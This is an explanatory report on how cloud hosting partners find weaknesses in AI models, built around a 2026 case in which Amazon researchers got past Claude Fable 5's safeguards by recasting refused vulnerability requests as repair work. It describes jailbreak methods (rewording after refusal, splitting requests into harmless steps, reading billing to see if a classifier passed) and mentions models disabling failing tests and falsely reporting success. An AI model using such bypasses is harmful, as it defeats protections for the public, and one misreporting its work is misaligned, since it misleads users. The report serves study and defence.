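# Warnings from cloud and platform partners about weaknesses in AI models, and what they should mean for release

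## What is a hosting partner, and what counts as a weakness in a model?

A hosting partner is a cloud company or platform that runs, sells or distributes an AI model made by another company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known examples. All three rent computing power to businesses and offer them a catalogue of outside models. The company that trains a model and decides whether to release it is the developer. Much of what follows concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

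Hosting partners sometimes find weaknesses that the developer missed. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's public launch, Amazon researchers found a way past some of its protections. The US government's response led Anthropic to withdraw the model for almost three weeks. A partner's ability to notice weaknesses and act on them depends on where it sits between the developer and the customer.

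### A bank that uses Claude through Amazon

Suppose a bank wants Claude to read loan documents. It already keeps its data with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, so it uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. AWS runs the model, which Anthropic trained. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer delivers its software to AWS, which copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it doesn't see the prompts (the text customers send to the model) or the answers.

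AWS does not keep the prompts sent to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 launched, AWS told customers that they had to let it pass their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which required 30 days' storage and human review. For every earlier Bedrock model, this data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By October 2026, AWS no longer shared any customer content with model developers, according to its *Data retention* page. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* terms, AWS itself stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what an automated filter flags. Some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026.

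*Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic wants to store data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and each looks harmless alone.

It is less clear how much review happens on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which describes looser restrictions for vetted security professionals, says that Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. But AWS's terms provide for such review by AWS staff. Anthropic may mean review that involves its own staff. Either way, AWS, not Anthropic, holds the record of what the bank asked Fable 5.

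Several parties can switch the model off. The bank can stop using it. AWS can suspend the bank immediately under its customer agreement if the bank's use poses a security risk to anyone. AWS must normally give customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, but not in an emergency or where the law requires the change. Anthropic has no access to the Bedrock accounts, so it has to ask AWS to act. On 12 June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic made that request because of a government order, so a government can also have a model switched off.

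### Other ways to host a model

Google's cloud works much as Bedrock does. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Google hosts and manages the service, and Anthropic can't access customers' content through it. Google employees may examine flagged prompts to any version of Fable or Mythos, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. Vetted security professionals are an exception to Anthropic's lack of access, because they must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to get the looser restrictions on Google's cloud.

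The same bank could also buy Claude from AWS without AWS running it. AWS (2026) announced Fable 5 on both Bedrock and a second service called Claude Platform on AWS. On the second service, the bank signs in with its AWS account and pays through its AWS bill, but Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic processes the prompts outside AWS's systems, while AWS handles billing and identity data. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Anthropic also operates, even where the machines belong to Microsoft. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so for them Microsoft is more a seller than an operator.

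A third arrangement has no operator between the developer and the user. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Meta has done this with its Llama models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, and neither Meta nor Hugging Face sees the prompts. Hugging Face can take down the page, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

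| | The cloud company runs the model | The developer runs it and the cloud company sells it | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Llama on Hugging Face |
| Who operates the model | AWS | Anthropic | Each user |
| Who can see prompts | AWS, within its retention rules | Anthropic, within its retention rules | Each user |
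| Who can stop it for everyone | AWS, on its own decision or at Anthropic's request | Anthropic | Nobody, once copies exist |

These arrangements can overlap. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and AWS also offers them on Bedrock. If AWS withdrew the models, anyone with a copy of the weights could still run them.

### Four kinds of weakness

A partner that reports a "weakness in a model" may have found any of four different problems, and the right response depends on which one.

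A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop people from using the model for harm. Amazon's finding was a jailbreak because its researchers worded their prompts so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from identifying.

Some flaws are in the software around a model, not in what the model has learned. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library that OpenAI used let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. AWS would be responsible for repairing a similar flaw in its own systems on Bedrock, and Anthropic might not be involved.

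A model may also have a dangerous capability that nobody has measured. For example, a developer might test how well its model attacks ordinary web servers, find the risk acceptable and release it. A partner that runs factories might then discover that the model is just as good at attacking industrial control equipment, an ability the developer never tested. This finding undercuts the assessment on which the developer based the release, even though the partner bypassed no safeguards, and repairing a filter may not be enough.

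Lastly, the model may behave badly without anyone trying to misuse it. When AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1, it advertised that the new model was less likely to disable a failing test to finish a programming job, and that it reports being stuck when it might otherwise have claimed success. A bank whose engineers rely on false claims of success could ship broken software.

Whether an output shows a weakness can also depend on who receives it. Anthropic's programme for vetted security professionals has three tiers, and the middle one lets members develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) for authorised testing. If an anonymous user of Fable 5 obtained the same output, it would point to a failed safeguard. A partner that tests under special access therefore has to record which restrictions applied to its account.

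### Safeguards, and what a jailbreak gets past

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several layers of protection on the model. Training teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Staff and automated systems review past traffic for patterns of misuse. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during the conversation and block those that look dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gives it only to approved organisations.

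No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. A request to find the security holes in a piece of code may come from its owner or from an attacker. Anthropic therefore has its classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made this margin wider than in any earlier launch, and accepted that more harmless requests would be refused.

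Some jailbreaks reach only into the margin, so the user gets something that Anthropic blocked out of caution and that is unlikely to do harm. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, which may or may not be dangerous. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, and developers fear this type most. SecurityWeek reported that outside testers, working for rewards, spent over 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5 before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's later finding does not contradict that result, because a model that withstands every attempt at a universal jailbreak can still have many narrow ones.

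Safeguards are weaker on models whose weights can be downloaded. Classifiers and later review of traffic work only where someone operates them, and a person who downloads the weights can run the model without any classifier. The model still has whatever refusal training the developer built in, but a modest amount of further training can often undo it.

### Why a bug gets a patch and a jailbreak gets rarer

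An ordinary software bug is in a specific part of the code. For example, a program might fail to check the length of an input, so an attacker sends one that is too long. The programmer adds the check and confirms that the old attack no longer works. The program then rejects every input above the limit, however the attacker words it. Patches sometimes fail. The first repair of the Log4j flaw in December 2021 was incomplete, and a second followed within days. But because the fault was a definite one, the second repair could address what the first had missed.

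A jailbreak can't be traced to a particular line of code. A model's tendency to refuse is spread over billions of weights that no engineer wrote by hand, and a person can word the same request in endlessly many ways. The developer can collect examples of the attack and train the model or a classifier to recognise similar ones, which lowers the success rate, but not to zero. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The classifier it trained after Amazon's report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

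Even if only a small fraction of attempts still succeed, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. These figures are not estimates of the risk from Fable 5, because real attempts are not independent and Anthropic says that what slips through may lack the detail an attacker needs. But they show why a developer wants someone to keep and examine the traffic, since a hundred near-identical requests from one account are easy to spot when they are reviewed together.

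Fixes also have to reach every place where the model runs. Anthropic can update its own service directly, but on Bedrock, where AWS operates the model, Anthropic presumably needs AWS's cooperation to deploy a new classifier.

### The stages of a release, and when a warning can arrive

A model usually reaches the public in steps. At first, only the developer's own staff use it. A hosting partner may already have a copy at this stage so that it can prepare its service. Fable 5, for example, was available on Bedrock on launch day, so AWS must have received it earlier. But a partner with a copy may not have permission or time to attack the model, so it will rarely have anything to report this early.

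The next group is selected partners with pre-release access. Anthropic provides this mainly through Project Glasswing, which gives organisations early use of its Mythos models for cyber defence. These partners can warn the developer before the public depends on the model, and the developer can then delay the launch without taking anything away from anyone except the partners.

In a limited launch, more customers get access at a pace the developer or the host controls. AWS opened Fable 5 to its customers' accounts gradually, based partly on how much each already used Bedrock. General availability follows, when any customer can sign up. A warning is harder to act on at this stage because restrictions interrupt people's work, and attackers may already know the technique. Amazon's report on Fable 5 came at this stage.

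Partners can also raise warnings when a withdrawn model is relaunched, because the partner that found the problem can test the fix. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, first on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow as soon as possible. Closely related models can be at different stages of release. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed every version of Fable as generally available and every version of Mythos as available only to approved partners.

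At any of these stages a partner has to decide whom to tell, and when. The long-standing custom in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, the two agree on a period for repair, and the finder publishes the details only afterwards. Secrecy during that period, called the embargo, helps keep attackers from learning of the flaw before users are protected. The deadline matters as much as the secrecy, because without it the maker would have little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Coordinated disclosure suits jailbreaks less well. An embargo on a bug can end when the patch is out, but a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, and publishing the method may also help attackers against other developers' models.

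## What happened when Amazon found a weakness in Claude Fable 5?

Amazon told Anthropic about the weakness privately, as coordinated disclosure requires. But on 11 June 2026, two days after Fable 5's launch, Amazon's chief executive also described it to senior US officials. The next day the Commerce Department put export controls on the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The main dates are well established, but much of the rest comes from unnamed officials and company insiders who had reason to favour their own side.

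### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic had treated this family of models as dangerous since the spring. In April 2026 it gave the first of them, Mythos Preview, to 12 US technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5 that it had hoped to offer the same abilities to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough.

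In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 scored far above the older Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 scored only about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the cyber tasks to that model. Anyone who got past the classifiers might therefore gain access to abilities that Anthropic meant only for approved organisations.

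In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On Tuesday 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5 only to the small group that already had Mythos Preview.

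### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers found a way past the newly released model's safeguards while stress-testing it, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. The most detailed public description of the researchers' work comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic privately showed her the report and asked for her opinion, which she published in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* through her company, Luta Security.

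By her account, the researchers used open-source software with flaws already listed in public catalogues, and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then got Fable 5 to help by presenting the task as ordinary repair work. In several further steps, they turned the output by hand into scripts that test whether a repair works.

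Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Moussouris mentions no exploit, but both accounts may describe the same output, because test scripts often check a repair by trying the attack.

Because the code in the experiment contained known and planted flaws, the researchers could check the model's answers and measure whether it would cooperate, but they couldn't show whether it would find flaws that nobody knows about. Yet press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) said the method opened up unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anything of the kind.

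Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also tested eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small and cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had only reached into the safety margin.

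This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with the report could check it using the same models. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the technique might do, because strong and weak models look alike on an easy task. Someone would have to try the technique on code whose flaws the weaker models miss to find out whether it could draw out Fable 5's rarer skills. Anthropic's published account does not describe such a test.

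Officials cared about the stronger model behind the safeguards. One told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, Haiku's ability to write the same demonstration is weak reassurance. Anthropic was judging the output, but the official was concerned about the model that a better version of the technique might unlock.

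Moussouris objected to calling the technique a bypass. People who defend software need to ask a model to fix a file, explain why the fix matters and write a test that confirms it. She argued that the researchers' prompts worked because they were requests of this kind, and that Anthropic could not block them without making the model worse at defence. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years winning exemptions for defenders.

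Her review has particular weight because she had read the report and described the method in enough detail for others to judge. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and the administration had its own reader. A White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). That remark is hard to weigh against Moussouris's account without knowing what the NSA examined or what it thought the findings proved.

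### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought up the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

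Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it didn't name them or describe their evidence. They may have tested Fable 5 themselves, or they may only have heard about Amazon's result, in which case their reports would be much weaker evidence than independent findings.

On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials to decide what to do. Around noon they asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios. Amodei then had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, Cai and Haslett reported. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a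 jailbreak that would remove all the safeguards, but Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic needed a licence to give anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, access to either model. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone, and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It added that no leading developer could launch a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone.

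The administration already distrusted Anthropic before Amazon found the weakness. Some weeks earlier, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had already received access, and officials said the company took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked its access. Officials at the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Department already wanted export controls at that point, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, which carried the Washington Post's reporting. When Amazon warned them about the weakness, officials saw it as the latest in a series of lapses.

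The warning therefore set off a measure that parts of the government already wanted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, went further and told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. It is hard to believe that the calls played no part, because Fable 5 had been on sale for two days without an order and the order came a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

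### Where the accounts conflict

It is still unclear whether Amazon volunteered its finding. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe a remark that Jassy made on his own initiative, but a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those conversations. Both accounts could be partly true if Jassy raised the subject and officials then asked for more. Amazon may also have tested Fable 5 either at the White House's request or on its own initiative, as Nolan noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

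Anthropic and the administration disagree about more than that. On 13 June David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had earlier run AI policy at the White House, gave the administration's version on X, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Two days later Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported further complaints from officials and replies from Anthropic's side.

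| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the government had cleared the launch | An official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and launched anyway | Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the launch |
| When officials first threatened export controls | A couple of weeks before the shutdown, over access to Mythos, the White House told Axios | On 12 June, after Amazon's finding, according to a person quoted by The Spokesman-Review |
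| Whether Amodei was available on 12 June | Officials told Cai and Haslett that he was at a wellness retreat | A spokesperson called this false, and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Sacks wrote that Amodei would neither fix nor withdraw the model | A source told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
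| What officials told Anthropic | A White House official spoke of "begging them for hours" to cooperate | A source told Axios that the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat |

The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a refusal. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a copy of Politico's report, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the models. Officials who had set a 90-minute deadline could call that a refusal, while Anthropic could just as honestly say it had asked for evidence. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's position "at the outset" was that it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real, which suggests that the position later softened. Both sides' accounts support only that Amodei disputed the seriousness of the finding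 and did not agree to withdraw the models that afternoon.

Anthropic already knew about the technique when it complained that it had received no details. In its statement of 12 June, it said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. But it didn't know the government's own reasoning, because the government had named no specific concern in its letter and had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic could therefore argue about Amazon's finding, but it had to guess whether the government had other reasons for the order.

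Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a single unnamed person who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access and how the White House had learned of it. Nolan's summary of the Semafor reporting contains the stronger claim that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but she too found no account of the evidence. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion may have come from the earlier dispute over the South Korean company, which was about a customer Anthropic had approved, not a jailbreak. None of these reports shows that anyone in China used the jailbreak Amazon discovered.

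### The export-control order and its legal basis

The US "deemed export" rule treats some disclosures made inside the country as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled technical designs to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, that counts as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents, and it normally concerns technology or source code that the foreign person gets to see. The Commerce Department applied the same idea to people who use a model over the internet.

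The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explained that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires. This letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against exports that risk ending up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

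The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when it restricted Fable 5. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

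The government could reply that access lets a foreign company copy the model through distillation, which involves sending the model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the export rules already address a similar case. A skilled person can work backwards from the version of a program that computers run to something like its source code, but the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If the chance of copying doesn't make sharing the finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for sharing a model's answers.

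The order was also broader than the military-intelligence rule. The rule concerns particular countries and uses, but the order covered every foreign national in the world. The letter didn't specify what military-intelligence use the models served. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that worry.

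Anthropic might also have argued that the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, raised a constitutional problem, since US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But Lawfare called the framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

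The order would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the weights, because handing those over transfers the model. But that order would not have addressed the weakness Amazon found, because a jailbreak works through ordinary prompts and answers. The department's own opinions had not restricted that kind of access.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, to question the procedure as well. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the law on emerging technology, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. Kessler confirmed in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said that an "is informed"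 letter did not require such a review. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online over the weekend of 13 and 14 June and arrived in Washington on Sunday night. The same day, a group of security experts, technology executives and investors published a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. They argued that companies should use security research to improve products and that governments should not use it to ban them. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The press reported that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

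The administration first let the more powerful model return. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak makes little difference to an approved user. The government could control the risk by choosing the users, which is impossible for a product on general sale.

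Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model less useful for defence, and the extra refusals support at least part of her prediction.

Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. If Anthropic's account is accurate and CAISI already thought highly of the original safeguards before 12 June, it is unclear what assessment supported the order. But CAISI may have reached its view only in the following weeks.

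Amazon reviewed the report and the evidence with Anthropic and the government. Anthropic named only the government as its partner in training the classifier, so it is unclear whether Amazon tested the fix before the relaunch.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July. Customers who used the model through AWS, whose parent company had found the flaw, had to wait longer than Anthropic's direct customers. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were also still waiting for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had to agree any wider access with the government.

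This is the closest documented case of a partner's finding shaping a release. Fable 5 returned with a safeguard built around Amazon's report, and Amazon had helped with the review. It is less clear how much the finding would have achieved without the order. Anthropic considered the technique minor on 12 June and never changed its assessment. It might still have adjusted a classifier at its own pace, but it would have had little reason to withdraw the model from every customer meanwhile.

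### Whether Amazon could have tested Fable 5 before the launch

Anthropic might have avoided the disruption if Amazon had found the weakness a week earlier. Anthropic could then have trained the classifier before anyone depended on the model. It is unclear whether Amazon had the chance to find it that early.

Amazon had worked with Mythos Preview since April, so its staff knew what this family of models could do. But that experience would not have revealed the flaw, which was in the classifiers that Anthropic added to Fable 5. The researchers could find it only by testing Fable 5 with its safeguards switched on. Even if AWS staff had permission to attack the copy they received before launch day, that copy may not have included the final classifiers.

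Anthropic gave some outsiders early access to the model. Its launch post mentions customers with early access who ran their own tests, and its 12 June statement mentions private organisations that attacked the safeguards, but neither passage identifies Amazon as a tester. Herrera and Nolan place Amazon's tests after the launch, and no account describes a warning from Amazon before 9 June.

If the researchers started on launch day, they tested three models, wrote a report and briefed their chief executive in about two days. They may have prepared the code and prompts earlier, perhaps while testing Mythos Preview, and run them again when Fable 5 came out. An Amazon team with access to the finished safeguards in May could have run the same test, but it isn't public whether Amazon asked for that access or whether Anthropic offered it.

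## How do hosting partners find weaknesses in models they did not build?

Amazon's researchers found the June weakness by attacking the product customers could buy. A hosting partner can also learn about weaknesses from early access to a model, its customers' traffic and people who report problems. Each of these methods provides different information, so each tends to reveal different kinds of weakness.

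### Early access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The launch partners included AWS, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Claude. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and in June it began adding about 150 more.

The partners used Mythos Preview mainly to search their own code for security holes, then checked whether the holes were real. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These flaws were in the partners' software, not in the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners also agreed to share what they learned.

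A partner can still learn a lot about the model from such work. Engineers see how well it handles real code, and a partner with unusual systems may discover an ability that Anthropic never tested. FIS, whose software moves money between financial institutions, tests Anthropic's models against its own systems through Glasswing. FIS might also notice bad behaviour during a long task, such as a model damaging a test system and reporting success.

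Scanning code with Mythos is a poor way to find a broken safeguard, because Mythos lacks the classifiers that protect Fable. The programme allows Mythos to produce working exploits, so a partner who gets one has not shown that a safeguard failed.

At least one host, AWS, did more than scan code. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, written for Fable 5's relaunch, AWS chief information security officer Amy Herzog said the company had been working with Anthropic and other Glasswing partners to refine the safeguards for this class of models. They agreed that the most important aim was to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. Herzog did not say when this work began, or whether any partner tried to break the finished classifiers before 9 June.

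Anthropic has promised governments that kind of test. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, with help from its technical staff. Anthropic made no such promise to hosting partners in the same announcement.

Glasswing may also give partners less of a head start than it did in the spring. Anthropic lists the same date for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (31 August), and again for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (9 November). If partners first received the new Mythos models on those dates, they had no time to study them before the matching Fable models went on sale. In its launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS relied on Anthropic's test results and mentioned no safety tests of its own. AWS may have run some and left them out, since a launch post is mostly an advertisement.

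### A partner's own red team

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A host's red team can work through an ordinary account on its own platform, with every safeguard switched on, so it tests the same system that customers and attackers use.

In June, Amazon's researchers followed a common pattern by asking openly and then rewording the request after a refusal. Testers might also break a request into steps that each look harmless. They repeat each version, because a prompt that fails once can succeed the next time, and record the wording, the model version and the number of attempts.

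Bedrock gives customers only limited feedback when a classifier blocks a request. They receive a refusal and the category of the restriction, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, but the documented reply includes no score showing how close the request came to passing. AWS charges nothing for a request blocked before the model starts writing, but it does charge for text written before a later block. Customers can therefore tell from the bill whether the prompt got past the first check.

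The tester also has to confirm which model answered, because Opus 4.8 can take over after a block. A tester who mistook its answer for Fable's would report a failure that never happened.

Hosts can compare models from different developers more easily than many outside testers can. Amazon Bedrock carries models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so one team can run the same prompts on all of them. When a technique gets around one model's safeguards, the team can check whether it also works on other companies' models and whether a weaker model gives the same answer when asked directly.

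Amazon's AI Red Team worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections before the relaunch, according to Herzog's post for AWS. She believed that with the new safeguards, the model was still very capable but did not give adversaries significant new security abilities. Her endorsement carries some weight because Amazon's researchers had got past the earlier safeguards. But Amazon also earns money when customers use Fable, and Herzog did not say what the team tried or how often it succeeded. The team may have attacked the new classifier or only advised on the design.

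A red team mostly finds the weaknesses it thinks to look for, so specialists in network security may never test the biology safeguards. A few successful prompts prove that a gap exists, but they don't show how many attackers would find it. The team may also overestimate what an attacker could get away with, because the host won't suspend an account it knows belongs to its own testers, even after hundreds of suspicious requests.

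### Monitoring of customer traffic

Real attackers try things that no tester has thought of, and a host can sometimes catch these attempts in its customers' traffic. How much the host learns depends on whether it keeps the prompts.

Just before Fable 5's launch, AWS did not keep customers' prompts or the model's answers. Its classifiers could label them with a type of harm and a level of confidence, and software looked for patterns in those labels. AWS could share the compiled results with the developer, but no person could read the prompts. If the software found a likely violation, AWS could email the customer for an explanation and suspend an account that didn't respond. This system could reveal that someone was producing a lot of attack code, but without the original wording it was much less useful for working out how that person had got past the safeguards.

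Anthropic's 30-day storage rule changed this for Covered Models, its term for Claude models whose abilities far exceed those of earlier ones and would create elevated risk if people misused them. They include every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Stored prompts can help expose the use of stolen credentials, because someone who logs in with a bank's credentials looks like the bank until their behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials among the forms of misuse the company had seen in the preceding months, along with fraud and cyberattacks in which AI agents acted destructively on their own.

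In June the Bedrock prompts went to Anthropic under a rule that customers objected to. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock was valuable because it was neutral ground between companies and developers. InfoQ also quoted a German user who called the rule a deal breaker, and a user with health data who could not legally share it without a further contract. Such objections affect safety as well as sales, because a customer that stays on Opus 4.8 to avoid the rule leaves no stored prompts for anyone to examine.

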